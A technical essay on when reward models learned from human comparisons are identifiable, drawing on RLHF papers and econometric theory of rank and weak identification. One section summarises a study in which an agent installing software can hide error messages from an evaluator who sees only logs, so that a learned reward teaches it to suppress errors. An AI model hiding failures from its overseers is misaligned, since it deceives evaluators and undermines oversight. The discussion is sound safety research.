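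### Why noisy choices reveal more

Perfectly reliable annotators would reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. Under logistic noise, the gap in reward between two options can be inferred from how often annotators pick the worse one. Perfectly reliable annotators always pick the better option, whatever the gap.

Skalse and colleagues show that the environment affects how much information about the reward is lost when comparisons of fragments are noiseless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes a choice, and in some environments the comparisons determine the reward up to this scaling. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another $1+\gamma$, annotators are exactly indifferent between taking the second once and the first twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In other environments no such ties exist, and any transformation that preserves the order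 of the rewards and keeps zero at zero fits the comparisons equally well.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this loss. A safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better than the safe one if the win is worth 11 (an expected reward of 0.5) and worse if it is worth 9 (an expected reward of −0.5). Noiseless annotators rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

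Logistic noise makes the difference identifiable, but detecting it would take many comparisons. With $\beta=1$, people would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. A few thousand comparisons would probably include no such choice in either case. Asking annotators whether they prefer the gamble itself to the safe outcome would take far fewer comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to a positive multiple, potential shaping with equal starting potentials, and changes to unreachable transitions. Their result does not require noise.

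In an unchanged environment, noisy comparisons of fragments or of full trajectories are enough to find an optimal policy, while noiseless comparisons of fragments can fail. But the advantage of noise depends on its exact form. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of decision noise would not reveal the sizes of gaps in this way.

### When the environment changes

A reward that is good enough in the environment where it was learned may fail in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both. A learned reward that assigns them 101 and −99 has the same expected value. If the probabilities shift to 60% and 40%, the true reward still averages 1, but the learned reward averages 21.

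Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any data source that depends only on the expected reward of each action. If an action's dynamics change, then for any expected value, some reward fits the data and gives the action that value under the new dynamics. This result covers many methods that infer rewards from demonstrations. It does not cover noisy comparisons, because annotators who compare the two outcomes separately would notice that one is worth 101 and the other −99. The problem also disappears if the reward cannot depend on the state in which an action ends.

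Noisy comparisons don't constrain the rewards of transitions that were unreachable during training, so a learned reward can produce the wrong behaviour in a new environment that uses them. If the new environment uses only transitions that were reachable in the old one, the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which preserves optimal behaviour under any dynamics with the same $\gamma$.

### What people are judging

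These theorems assume that annotators add up rewards, as in the partial-return model, and not that they go by regret. To define regret, write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the best available from $s$ overall. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

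Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. Segments with zero regret always rank highest, so the ranking identifies the optimal actions. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in the noiseless setting and several others. In a task that can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves comparisons of equally long segments unchanged when there is no discounting, but it can reverse which behavior is optimal. For example, an agent that loses 1 per step should finish as soon as possible, but if 2 is added to each step's reward, it gains 1 per step and should never finish.

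This is consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine every possible reward, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues require equal lengths. In the Jacobian, the effect of the constant on an undiscounted comparison is the difference between the two segments' lengths. Adding the constant is therefore a null direction, which a rank test would detect, exactly when every comparison is between segments of equal length. With one-step segments, the discount factor also has no effect on partial-return choices, but a rank test would detect this only if $\gamma$ were an unknown parameter of the model, and most reward models take it as given.

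No rank test can show whether people's preferences follow partial return or regret. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the goal, and annotators compare single steps by regret. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0, and a step away has a regret of 2 because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. Annotators therefore prefer the step towards the goal 88% of the time. A partial-return model fitted to these choices gives that step a reward 2 higher than the step away, although their true rewards are equal. Once the constant is fixed, the fit is unique and matches the choices exactly.

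The fitted reward is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so with a suitable constant it still leads the agent to the goal. If the goal moves, the true reward remains correct, but the fitted reward leads the agent to the old location.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world with delivery tasks. The regret model predicted those preferences better than a model that adds up rewards, and it produced policies that fitted people's interests better. This is decent evidence against the summed-reward model in simple tasks. It is less clear that the regret model describes annotators judging long or technical work, because it assumes they can recognise an optimal decision.

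### What the evaluator cannot see

Annotators also judge behaviour from incomplete evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluator who sees observations $o$ instead of the full sequence of states, and forms beliefs about what happened. The matrix $B$ contains those beliefs, with one row for each observation sequence. If $G$ lists the true return of each state sequence, the evaluator compares the entries of $BG$, which are the expected returns given the observations.

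With full observation, logistic choices determine the returns up to one constant. With partial observation they can leave more open, even if the developer knows $B$ exactly. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a list of state rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the feedback exactly when it differs from the true one by a constant plus an element of

$$\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

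These are changes in the returns that some reward could produce but that never alter the evaluator's expectations.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average reward over the two cases. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent suppressed errors. A reward function that gives 5 for every success and one that gives 4 for success without suppression and 14 for success with it both average 5. A policy trained on the second would learn to hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is optimal even in the original environment.

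In Jacobian terms, the danger is a direction that $B\Gamma$ sends to zero but $\Gamma$ does not. A rank check can find this direction if the developer has put the right $B$ into the model, but a check that assumes full observation uses only $\Gamma$ and misses it. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in the returns. Their bound on the errors in the returns grows as the relevant singular values of $B$ shrink.

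Small simulations partly support this. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four cases, while learning with the correct $B$ found the optimal action in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there. Real annotators' beliefs would have to be estimated, which may be harder than estimating the reward. Showing annotators the full evidence for some comparisons seems more practical, and Lang and colleagues suggest mixing full observations with partial ones, which are easier to collect.

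### An unknown kind of noise

The link function converts a reward gap into a choice probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, this function is logistic. Suppose instead that we know only that it is increasing and symmetric between the two options.

Suppose response A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with reward gaps of 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. Another increasing curve, which passes through 73% at 1, 88% at 100 and 95% at 101, fits them with gaps of 1 and 100. The data still show the order of the responses and that B is closer to A than to C, but little else about the sizes of the gaps.

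More responses would narrow the range of possible rewards, because pairs with equal choice probabilities must have equal reward gaps under any such curve. A dense enough set of responses would determine the rewards up to a shift and a positive multiple. With only a few responses, most of the information about the size of the gaps comes from the logistic assumption. The Bradley–Terry Jacobian has full rank in this example once the level of the rewards is fixed, but it does not show how much the inferred rewards depend on the choice of curve.

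Some reward models relax the assumption by learning how much opinions vary about each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the value of response $y$ is normally distributed with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$. The probability of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2+s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

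where $\Phi_N$ is the normal distribution function. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes nothing. This is a null direction that a rank test on the larger model would detect, and it matters to anyone who trains on the mean score with a fixed drift penalty.

The remedy is to add anchors, which are judgements of single responses against fixed standards. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response exceeds two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the corresponding normal quantiles. Then

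$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. A response that exceeds them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2.

Two anchors therefore separate a response that people agree is decent from one that divides them. The formula holds only if everyone applies the same two thresholds to every response. Existing preference datasets mostly lack anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues obtained theirs from other reward models and language-model judges. These labels fix the scale mathematically, but the scale is the judging model's and may differ from the one behind human comparisons.

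### More than one kind of annotator

An even split between two responses can also mean that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A mixture model represents such disagreement by giving each group its own reward. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. Each alternative $i$ has a positive quality $\theta_i$, and the qualities sum to one. People pick their first choice with probability equal to its quality, then pick each next one from those left with probability proportional to its quality. With two alternatives, this is Bradley–Terry with $r_i=\log\theta_i$.

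In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) estimate such mixtures by the generalized method of moments. Their moments are probabilities of events such as "A comes first" or "A comes first and B second". For two groups and at least four alternatives, they prove that the estimator converges to the true values as the number of rankings grows. In simulations, it ran much faster than an established likelihood-based algorithm and was about as accurate.

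However, GMM cannot separate mixtures that imply the same ranking probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that a model with $k$ groups is not identified when there are $2k-1$ or fewer alternatives, meaning that some different mixtures give identical ranking probabilities. Their construction yields a simple case with two groups and three alternatives. In both mixtures below, B and C have equal quality within each group.

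| | Share of annotators | Quality of A | Quality of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture 1, first group | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mixture 1, second group | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixture 2, first group | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mixture 2, second group | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each of the six possible rankings has the same probability in both mixtures, and both put A first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Yet a fifth of the annotators in the first mixture consider A the worst option, while none in the second do. A developer worried about overriding a minority could not learn from any number of such rankings whether that minority exists.

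A rank test on the mixture would detect this case. The share of the first group and the quality of A in each group can all vary without breaking the symmetry between B and C. These three parameters can change only two free probabilities, so there is a null direction. A test on a single Plackett–Luce reward would show full rank and miss the problem.

Two groups can always be identified when there are at least four alternatives, although their labels can be swapped. For $m\ge6$ alternatives, Zhao and colleagues prove that up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2\rfloor!$ groups are generically identified, meaning that any exceptions occupy zero volume in the parameter space. With ten alternatives, this covers up to 24 groups. An earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Neither result covers four groups with five alternatives, so those blocs may not be the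 only ones that fit.

Pairwise comparisons carry less information than rankings. A ranking of four responses connects several choices by the same person, while separate comparisons may each come from a different person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that two-group Bradley–Terry mixtures are still generically identified from pairwise choice probabilities when there are at least five items. Five is a plausible minimum because four items give only six pairs for seven unknowns, while five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

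The theorem uses the choice probability for every pair among the same five items. Preference data for language models often contain just one pair per prompt, so applying the theorem would require strong assumptions about how the groups' tastes carry over between prompts. Collecting full rankings or recording which comparisons came from the same annotator would be safer.

### Full rank inside the wrong model

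Bradley–Terry can be tested to some extent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* writes the log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j),$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how well annotators notice the difference and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as favouring a familiar format. A single Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, for example from A to B to C and back to A. Uneven attention usually breaks this condition.

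The paper applies the test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, measured by a weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The misfit is real but small, and its cause is unclear, because pooling different prompts and annotators can also create cycles.

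A Bradley–Terry model that fits the data poorly can rank options incorrectly even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but uneven attention leads people to choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. If the three pairs are equally common, the model ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

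Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such a fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Closeness here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The fitted rewards therefore depend on the mix of comparisons. In the approximation that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* uses for small log odds, A would come first if B–C comparisons were less than a third as common as each of the others. A developer could test the assumed choice model by reweighting a very large dataset. If a well-measured contrast changes, the model is probably wrong.

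Even a reward that fits the comparisons perfectly may not reflect what people value. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds automatically if the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two generators, with densities $p_+$ and $p_-$. The fitted reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, up to a constant. Suppose 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones use bullet points, and the two generators differ in no other way. A response with bullet points then gets a reward about 2.8 higher than one without, whatever people think of bullet points.

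The same problem can arise when no human annotator notices a mistake. Let A be a correct answer, B an equally fluent answer with a subtle error, and C an incoherent one. The following two explanations imply the same choices.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Explanation 1: reward gap | Explanation 2: reward gap | Explanation 2: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 50% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
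| B with C | 88% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A with C | 88% | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Under the first explanation, annotators notice everything and regard A and B as equally good. Under the second, they miss the error in A and judge A as though it were B, but would value correctness if they saw the error. The log odds sum to zero around the cycle, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. With C's reward fixed at zero, the model's Jacobian also has full rank. After 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, the two eigenvalues of the total information matrix are about 350 and 2,000. The estimated gap between A and B is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.03, although the true gap may be 2.

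Adding attention to the model would reveal the ambiguity, because the model would then have five unknowns and only three choice probabilities. But this larger model fails the rank test for every possible dataset of this kind. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that if default tendencies are also free, any reward fits any set of choice probabilities. A rank test is therefore informative about the human's reward only to the extent that the choice model is independently justified.

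A developer could get some of those grounds by marking the relevant passage, giving annotators more time or providing a fact-checking tool, and then repeating the A–B comparison. The split would stay at 50% under the first explanation and rise to 88% under the second if annotators now fully noticed the difference. A hundred new comparisons would be enough to tell these two results apart. If attention improved by an unknown amount, the developer could learn from the new split which answer people prefer, but not by how much.

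The intervention must change what annotators notice without changing what they value, but marking a passage might persuade them that the error matters more than they otherwise would have thought. Anchors from the same inattentive annotators would not help here, because those annotators would judge A and B equally good against any threshold.

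## What econometric theory proves about rank and weak identification

If annotators do follow the assumed choice model, theorems from econometrics settle what the rank of the Jacobian shows for rewards that are linear in fixed features, but leave much unresolved for neural networks.

### Rothenberg's theorem

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under mild conditions a parameter is locally identified exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. One condition that is important here is that the true parameter must be a regular point of the matrix, meaning that the matrix has constant rank in some neighbourhood of that parameter.

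Only half of the theorem needs this condition. Let $m(\theta)$ be the vector of expected moments, with $m(\theta_0)=0$. Close to $\theta_0$, $m(\theta)\approx G(\theta-\theta_0)$. If $G$ has full column rank and its smallest singular value is $s$, the right-hand side has length at least $s\|\theta-\theta_0\|$. Near enough to $\theta_0$, the approximation error is smaller than that, so $m$ cannot be zero at any other nearby point. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2009) shows that this argument requires only that $m$ be differentiable at $\theta_0$.

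The converse does need a regular point. Poskitt (2023) shows in *On GMM Inference* that, for moment conditions, if the Jacobian has the same rank $q<p$ everywhere near $\theta_0$, the nearby solutions form a connected set of dimension $p-q$. For example, suppose the data establish that $\theta_1\theta_2=2$, as they could for the earlier reward $\theta_1\theta_2\phi$. The Jacobian $(\theta_2,\theta_1)$ has rank one at and near every solution, so the solutions form a curve.

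For Bradley–Terry rewards that are linear in fixed features, the rank of the information matrix determines whether the weights are identified. This rank depends only on the feature differences, so it is the same at every $\theta$ and every point is regular. If the rank is deficient, other weights fit the data exactly as well. If it is full, any two different sets of weights give different reward gaps on some of the compared pairs, and therefore different choice probabilities, so the weights are globally identified. This is a case of Rothenberg's theorem on exponential families, which the online notes *Rothenberg (1971)* summarise.

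Poskitt also proves what a developer can still learn when the rank is deficient. As the sample grows, the set of parameter values that minimise the GMM criterion converges to the set of true solutions. A linear combination of the parameters has a consistent and approximately normal estimate if it is orthogonal to every null direction and the nonzero singular values do not shrink too fast. The earlier rule about reward contrasts therefore has a published basis in GMM theory.

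### When the rank changes from point to point

A nonlinear reward can have irregular points, where a deficient rank doesn't show whether the parameters are identified. The earlier condition $(\theta-2)^3=0$ has only one solution, so $\theta$ is identified, but the rank is zero there and one everywhere else, so Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply. If the data instead imply $\theta_1\theta_2=0$ and the true values are both zero, the rank is also zero at the truth and one everywhere else, but the parameters are unidentified because any point on either axis is a solution.

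An auditor can check whether a point is irregular by changing the parameters slightly at random and recomputing the rank of the Jacobian. A small enough change can raise the rank but cannot lower it. If the rank rises, the point is irregular, and the original deficiency does not settle whether the reward model is underdetermined.

Oberski (2019), in *Rank-deficiencies in a reduced information latent variable model*, warns against ignoring irregular points, even though they usually occupy zero volume in the parameter space, because estimates are also unstable near them. One of Oberski's examples is a survey model with two hidden traits, each measured by two questions. Its Jacobian loses rank only when the traits are exactly uncorrelated, but a correlation close to zero is enough to make the estimates unstable.

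A reward with one parameter shows what this instability looks like. Let the reward be $\theta^2$ per unit of detail plus $\theta$ per unit of humour. Annotators compare only pairs in which one response has one more unit of detail and the humour is equal. The log odds of choosing the more detailed response are then $\theta^2$. (The formula is artificial, but networks also reuse the same parameters to score different qualities.)

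If the true $\theta$ is zero, annotators split evenly. The derivative of the log odds $\theta^2$ is $2\theta$, which is zero here, yet $\theta=0$ is the only value that fits. Econometricians call this second-order identification, because the second derivative rules out other values when the first does not. After 10,000 comparisons, the estimated log odds have a standard error of 0.02. In about half of all samples they are negative, and the best estimate of $\theta$ is zero. If they are 0.02, the best estimates are 0.14 and −0.14, which fit the data equally well. Halving the error in $\theta$ takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four times.

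Kruiniger (2023), in *Large sample properties of GMM estimators under second-order identification*, derives the general behaviour when one direction has this problem. The estimate in that direction has an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ and is not normally distributed. Estimates of the other parameters keep the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but their distributions are mixtures of normals. The developer in the example would know the weight on detail to within a few hundredths but the weight on humour much less precisely.

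The Fisher information is zero in this example, just as it would be if the data contained nothing about $\theta$. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, explains that Fisher information does not distinguish the two cases because it measures only linear effects, while identification also depends on nonlinear ones.

### Two solutions, both with full rank

If the true $\theta$ is 1, annotators choose the more detailed response 73% of the time, as they would if $\theta$ were −1. The derivative is 2 at one solution and −2 at the other, so the Jacobian has full rank at both. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error around either solution is about 0.01. A developer who finds one solution would see full rank and a precise estimate, but could still have the sign of the humour weight wrong.

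Kruiniger discusses an econometric model in which the same thing happens. Each person's outcome this year is $\rho$ times last year's outcome, plus a personal constant and a random shock. When the true $\rho$ is 1, one of the moment conditions reduces to

$$(1-\rho)(\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1^2)=0,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the shocks in the first two years. If the variances differ, there are two solutions, 1 and $\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$, and the derivative is nonzero at both. If they are equal, there is one solution and the derivative is zero. A rank test would therefore pass the case with two solutions and flag the case with one. Kruiniger points out that an economist could still recover $\rho$ in the first case, because two solutions arise only when $\rho=1$. A reward model would need a similar outside argument to choose between its solutions.

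Chen and colleagues show that, with one parameter, the nearest other solution is at least $|m'|/L$ from the truth, where $m'$ is the derivative at the truth and $L$ is half the largest second derivative. In the humour example this distance is $2/1=2$, which equals the gap between 1 and −1. With several parameters, the same reasoning gives a minimum distance of $s/L$, where $s$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian. For a given $L$, a larger $s$ guarantees that other solutions are further away, so finding a large $s$ is more useful than finding only that the Jacobian has full rank. For a neural network, it is difficult to find a usable bound on $L$.

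*Detecting Identification Failure in Moment Condition Models* (2019) proposes replacing the Jacobian with a quasi-Jacobian that becomes singular when either local or global identification fails.

### Degrees of weakness

Ordinary large-sample theory is a poor guide to weak identification because it holds the model fixed as the sample grows, so even scarce information eventually becomes plentiful.

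Stock and Wright changed the thought experiment in 2000. They split the parameters into a weakly identified part $\alpha$ and a well-identified part $\beta$, and let the expected moments be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,m_1(\alpha,\beta)+m_2(\beta).$$

The part of the moments that depends on $\alpha$ flattens as the sample grows, at the same rate as the sampling noise shrinks. The ratio of signal to noise therefore stays constant, and the limit keeps the skewed or two-peaked distributions that economists see in real samples. This flattening is an assumption made to better approximate the one sample at hand, not a claim that collecting more data flattens the moments.

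Andrews and Guggenberger (2017), in *Asymptotic Size of Kleibergen's LM and Conditional LR Tests*, measure the strength of identification by the smallest singular value $s$ of the expected Jacobian. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ comparisons in the comparison graph link two groups of responses that are otherwise well measured. If each moment condition is rescaled to have unit variance, $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$, so $\sqrt n\,s$ is proportional to $\sqrt m$.

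| Identification | Smallest singular value | Linking comparisons | Standard estimate of the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $\sqrt n\,s$ stays bounded | $m$ stays fixed | Never settles on the truth |
| Semi-strong | $s\to0$ but $\sqrt n\,s\to\infty$ | $m$ grows more slowly than $n$ | Reaches the truth at a slower rate |
| Strong | $s$ stays above a positive number | $m$ grows in proportion to $n$ | Reaches the truth at the usual rate |

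The rescaling is necessary for maximum-likelihood moments because, in a direction that few comparisons test, the score's derivative (the signal) and its variance (the noise) are both close to zero. After rescaling, the square of $\sqrt n\,s$ is the total information in the weakest direction, which was only 1.0 in the four-response example with four linking comparisons.

Nonlinear models can need more than semi-strong identification. Antoine and Renault (2012), in *Testing Identification Strength*, give a sufficient condition for standard inference, which is that the Jacobian shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$. The reason is that the estimation error in the weak direction is of order $1/(\sqrt n\,s)$. If the moments are curved, the derivative at the estimate differs from the derivative at the truth by about that much. Standard theory treats the two derivatives as equal, so the difference has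 to be small compared with $s$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,s}\ll s\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s\gg n^{-1/4}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. Suppose the true $\theta$ in the humour example is also 0.1, so the rescaled derivative is about 0.1 and $\sqrt n\,s$ is about 10. The log odds are then 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, so about 31% of samples give an estimate of exactly zero for $\theta$, even though $\sqrt n\,s$ seems comfortably large. The derivative is zero at that estimate, so the usual formula gives an infinite standard error. Moments that are linear in the parameters avoid this problem because their derivative is the same everywhere.

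Checking parameters one at a time can also miss weak identification. Andrews and Guggenberger use the term joint weak identification for cases where every column of the Jacobian looks strong but some combination of the columns nearly cancels. In the toy reward for accuracy and politeness, for example, each column of the coefficient matrix has length about 1.4, but the smallest singular value is 0.005.

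Stock and Wright's split into $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is hard to apply to a reward model, since someone has to say in advance which parameters are weak. Andrews and Guggenberger knew of only one nonlinear model for which anyone had verified this assumption exactly, and that model was a local approximation to the one of interest. Antoine and Renault (2024), in *GMM with Nearly-Weak Identification*, drop the split and allow different directions in parameter space to have different rates, which is closer to what an auditor of a neural network would need. These rates still don't supply a cutoff, because they describe what happens as samples grow, and a developer has one dataset, which could belong to a weak sequence or a strong one.

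### Infinitely many parameters

A theorem that assumes a fixed, finite number of parameters may apply poorly to a network with billions of them. At the opposite extreme, the reward can be any function. Full rank then corresponds to an injective derivative, which means that every nonzero change in the function changes the moments to first order. Chen and colleagues show that this condition is no longer enough for local identification.

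Their counterexample can be read as a story about prompts. Take an endless list of prompts, where prompt $j$ appears with probability $p_j$ and has an unknown reward gap $\alpha_j$ whose true value is zero. The condition for each prompt is $f(\alpha_j)=0$, and $f$ is a smooth, bounded curve with slope 1 at zero that crosses zero only at 0 and 1. At the truth, the derivative of the whole system is the identity, so there is no null direction. But a reward with gaps of 0 on the first $k$ prompts and 1 on all the others also satisfies every condition. Its distance from the truth is

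$$\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\alpha_j^4\Big)^{1/4}=\Big(\sum_{j>k}p_j\Big)^{1/4}.$$

If $p_j=2^{-j}$, the distance is about 0.18 for $k=10$ and 0.03 for $k=20$. False solutions exist arbitrarily close to the truth, and each is badly wrong on prompts that rarely appear.

Chen and colleagues offer two repairs. One is to require that the derivative be onto as well as injective, which gives it a continuous inverse. Many economic models fail this requirement. The other is to exclude changes for which nonlinearity could overwhelm the first-order effect, keeping only those rewards for which

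$$\|m'(\alpha-\alpha_0)\|>L\,\|\alpha-\alpha_0\|^r,$$

where $L$ and $r$ bound the nonlinearity. In the counterexample, it is enough to assume that every gap is smaller than $1/L$.

A plain Bradley–Terry model with a free reward for every response avoids this failure because the logistic function is strictly increasing. Mixtures of annotators and networks with shared parameters have no such guarantee. A real network has finitely many parameters, so full rank still implies local identification, but the smallest singular value may be so close to zero that the safe radius $s/L$ rules out almost no other parameter values. I think this is the more realistic worry for reward models, and computing the rank would not reveal it.

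### Inference without a strength test

It is risky to run a strength test first and then trust ordinary confidence intervals if the model passes, because some weakly identified models will pass by chance and the intervals are not adjusted for this. Economists have therefore developed tests that are valid whether identification is strong, weak or absent.

The oldest, which Anderson and Rubin published in 1949, works by asking of each candidate $\theta$ whether the data are compatible with it. If $\theta$ is the true value, the sample moments $\bar g(\theta)$ should differ from zero only by noise. With $k$ moment conditions and an estimated variance matrix $\hat\Omega(\theta)$, the statistic

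$$S(\theta)=n\,\bar g(\theta)'\,\hat\Omega(\theta)^{-1}\,\bar g(\theta)$$

then has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The Jacobian does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether it is large, small or zero. The confidence set consists of every $\theta$ that the test does not reject.

In the humour example, the simplest moment condition is that the predicted share of picks equals the observed share. If annotators choose the more detailed response in 73.1% of 10,000 comparisons, the 95% set has two separate pieces, about 0.98 to 1.02 and about −1.02 to −0.98, which show the ambiguity that the rank test missed. If the share is 50.5%, the set runs from −0.24 to 0.24 and remains valid even though the derivative may be zero.

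The score for this reward is $2\theta(c-\sigma(\theta^2))$, which is zero at $\theta=0$ whatever the annotators choose. A test based only on the score could therefore never reject $\theta=0$, even if the data ruled it out. More generally, when a likelihood model loses identification, the variance matrix of the score also becomes singular. *Identification- and singularity-robust inference for moment condition models* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2019) modifies the Anderson–Rubin test so that it rejects true values at the right rate even then. Because the modified test still cannot reject $\theta=0$ here using the score alone, a developer would also want moment conditions that do not vanish there, such as the match between predicted and observed shares.

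The Anderson–Rubin test loses power when there are many moment conditions. Its 5% cutoff is 3.8 with one condition and 67.5 with 50, and most of those 50 may carry little information about the parameter. Kleibergen's test reduces this loss. It estimates the Jacobian at the candidate value, subtracts the part that is correlated with the sample moments, and tests the moments only in the $p$ directions given by the columns of the adjusted Jacobian, one for each parameter. Andrews and Guggenberger (2017) prove that the test has the correct error rate in large samples under fairly general conditions, including joint weak identification. Kleibergen's test has no power advantage over the Anderson–Rubin test when there are as many conditions as parameters, as with maximum likelihood.

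Robust tests are not always the most powerful. *Inference in Second-Order Identified Models* studies the model with $\rho=1$ and finds that the ordinary Wald test has more power than a generalised Anderson–Rubin test, which has more power than Kleibergen's test. That is plausible, since Kleibergen's test relies on a Jacobian that is close to zero in this model.

The confidence sets can also be infinitely wide. Stock and colleagues cite Dufour's 1997 theorem that, under weak identification, any confidence set with guaranteed coverage must have infinite expected volume. The data do not contain enough information to justify a finite interval. A small set does not always mean the estimate is precise, either. The Anderson–Rubin test also rejects when the moment conditions are false, so the set may shrink or disappear if Bradley–Terry is slightly wrong.

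For a reward model, the biggest drawback is probably computation. The direct method tests every candidate set of parameter values. The repaired tests are fast for small problems, and Andrews and Guggenberger ran one with four conditions and one parameter more than 29,000 times a minute on a laptop. But a grid with ten values for each of 4,096 reward weights has $10^{4096}$ points. Andrews and Guggenberger's tests for a subset of the parameters avoid the full grid, but they assume that all the other parameters are strongly identified, which is in doubt here. It seems more practical to search for the highest and lowest values of one reward contrast among the parameter values that pass the test. The resulting interval is valid but tends to be wide, because the cutoff must allow for every condition in the test.

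Opinion on pretesting is less settled than these arguments might suggest. Stock and colleagues recommend measuring instrument strength in the standard linear model, and prefer a fully robust method when the instruments are weak. The abstract for Antoine's Tinbergen Institute seminar *Testing Identification Strength* (2014) reports that pretesting particular groups of parameters can give shorter confidence regions with about the same coverage. The null hypothesis in that approach is that standard theory is unreliable, so a model passes only if the test rejects the null. A rank test for reward models should set up its null hypothesis the same way.

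### Keeping a set of rewards

Under the robust approach, a developer would keep every reward that the data do not reject, then decide how to use them based on the application. In best-of-N sampling, the system could return a response if every reward in the set ranks it first, and otherwise request another human judgement. In the humour example with a 73.1% share, all the remaining rewards score more detail higher, but they differ completely on humour. About 30 comparisons of responses that differ only in humour would almost certainly resolve this.

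Policy optimisation is harder because it needs one score for each response. The developer could fix a reference response and score every other response by its lowest contrast with the reference across the set. The pessimistic rule that Zhu and colleagues studied is a version of this for linear rewards. When a contrast is unbounded below, its lowest value is minus infinity, so the trained model would never produce that response. This is sensible for strange outputs that no annotator has seen, but it would also rule out good responses of a new kind until someone had compared them with familiar ones. The developer would therefore have to keep collecting comparisons as the model changes.

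## Simulation evidence on tests for identification failure

The theorems above describe the true Jacobian, but a developer only has an estimate of it. An estimate almost always has full rank, even when the true Jacobian does not, because rank-deficient matrices take up zero volume among all matrices, so any random error moves the estimate away from them. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, use the extreme example of a true 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all zero. If each entry is estimated with an independent error with a standard error of 0.01, the estimate has rank two with certainty, and its smaller singular value is typically about 0.004. The developer therefore has to test whether a singular value this small could be due to estimation error alone.

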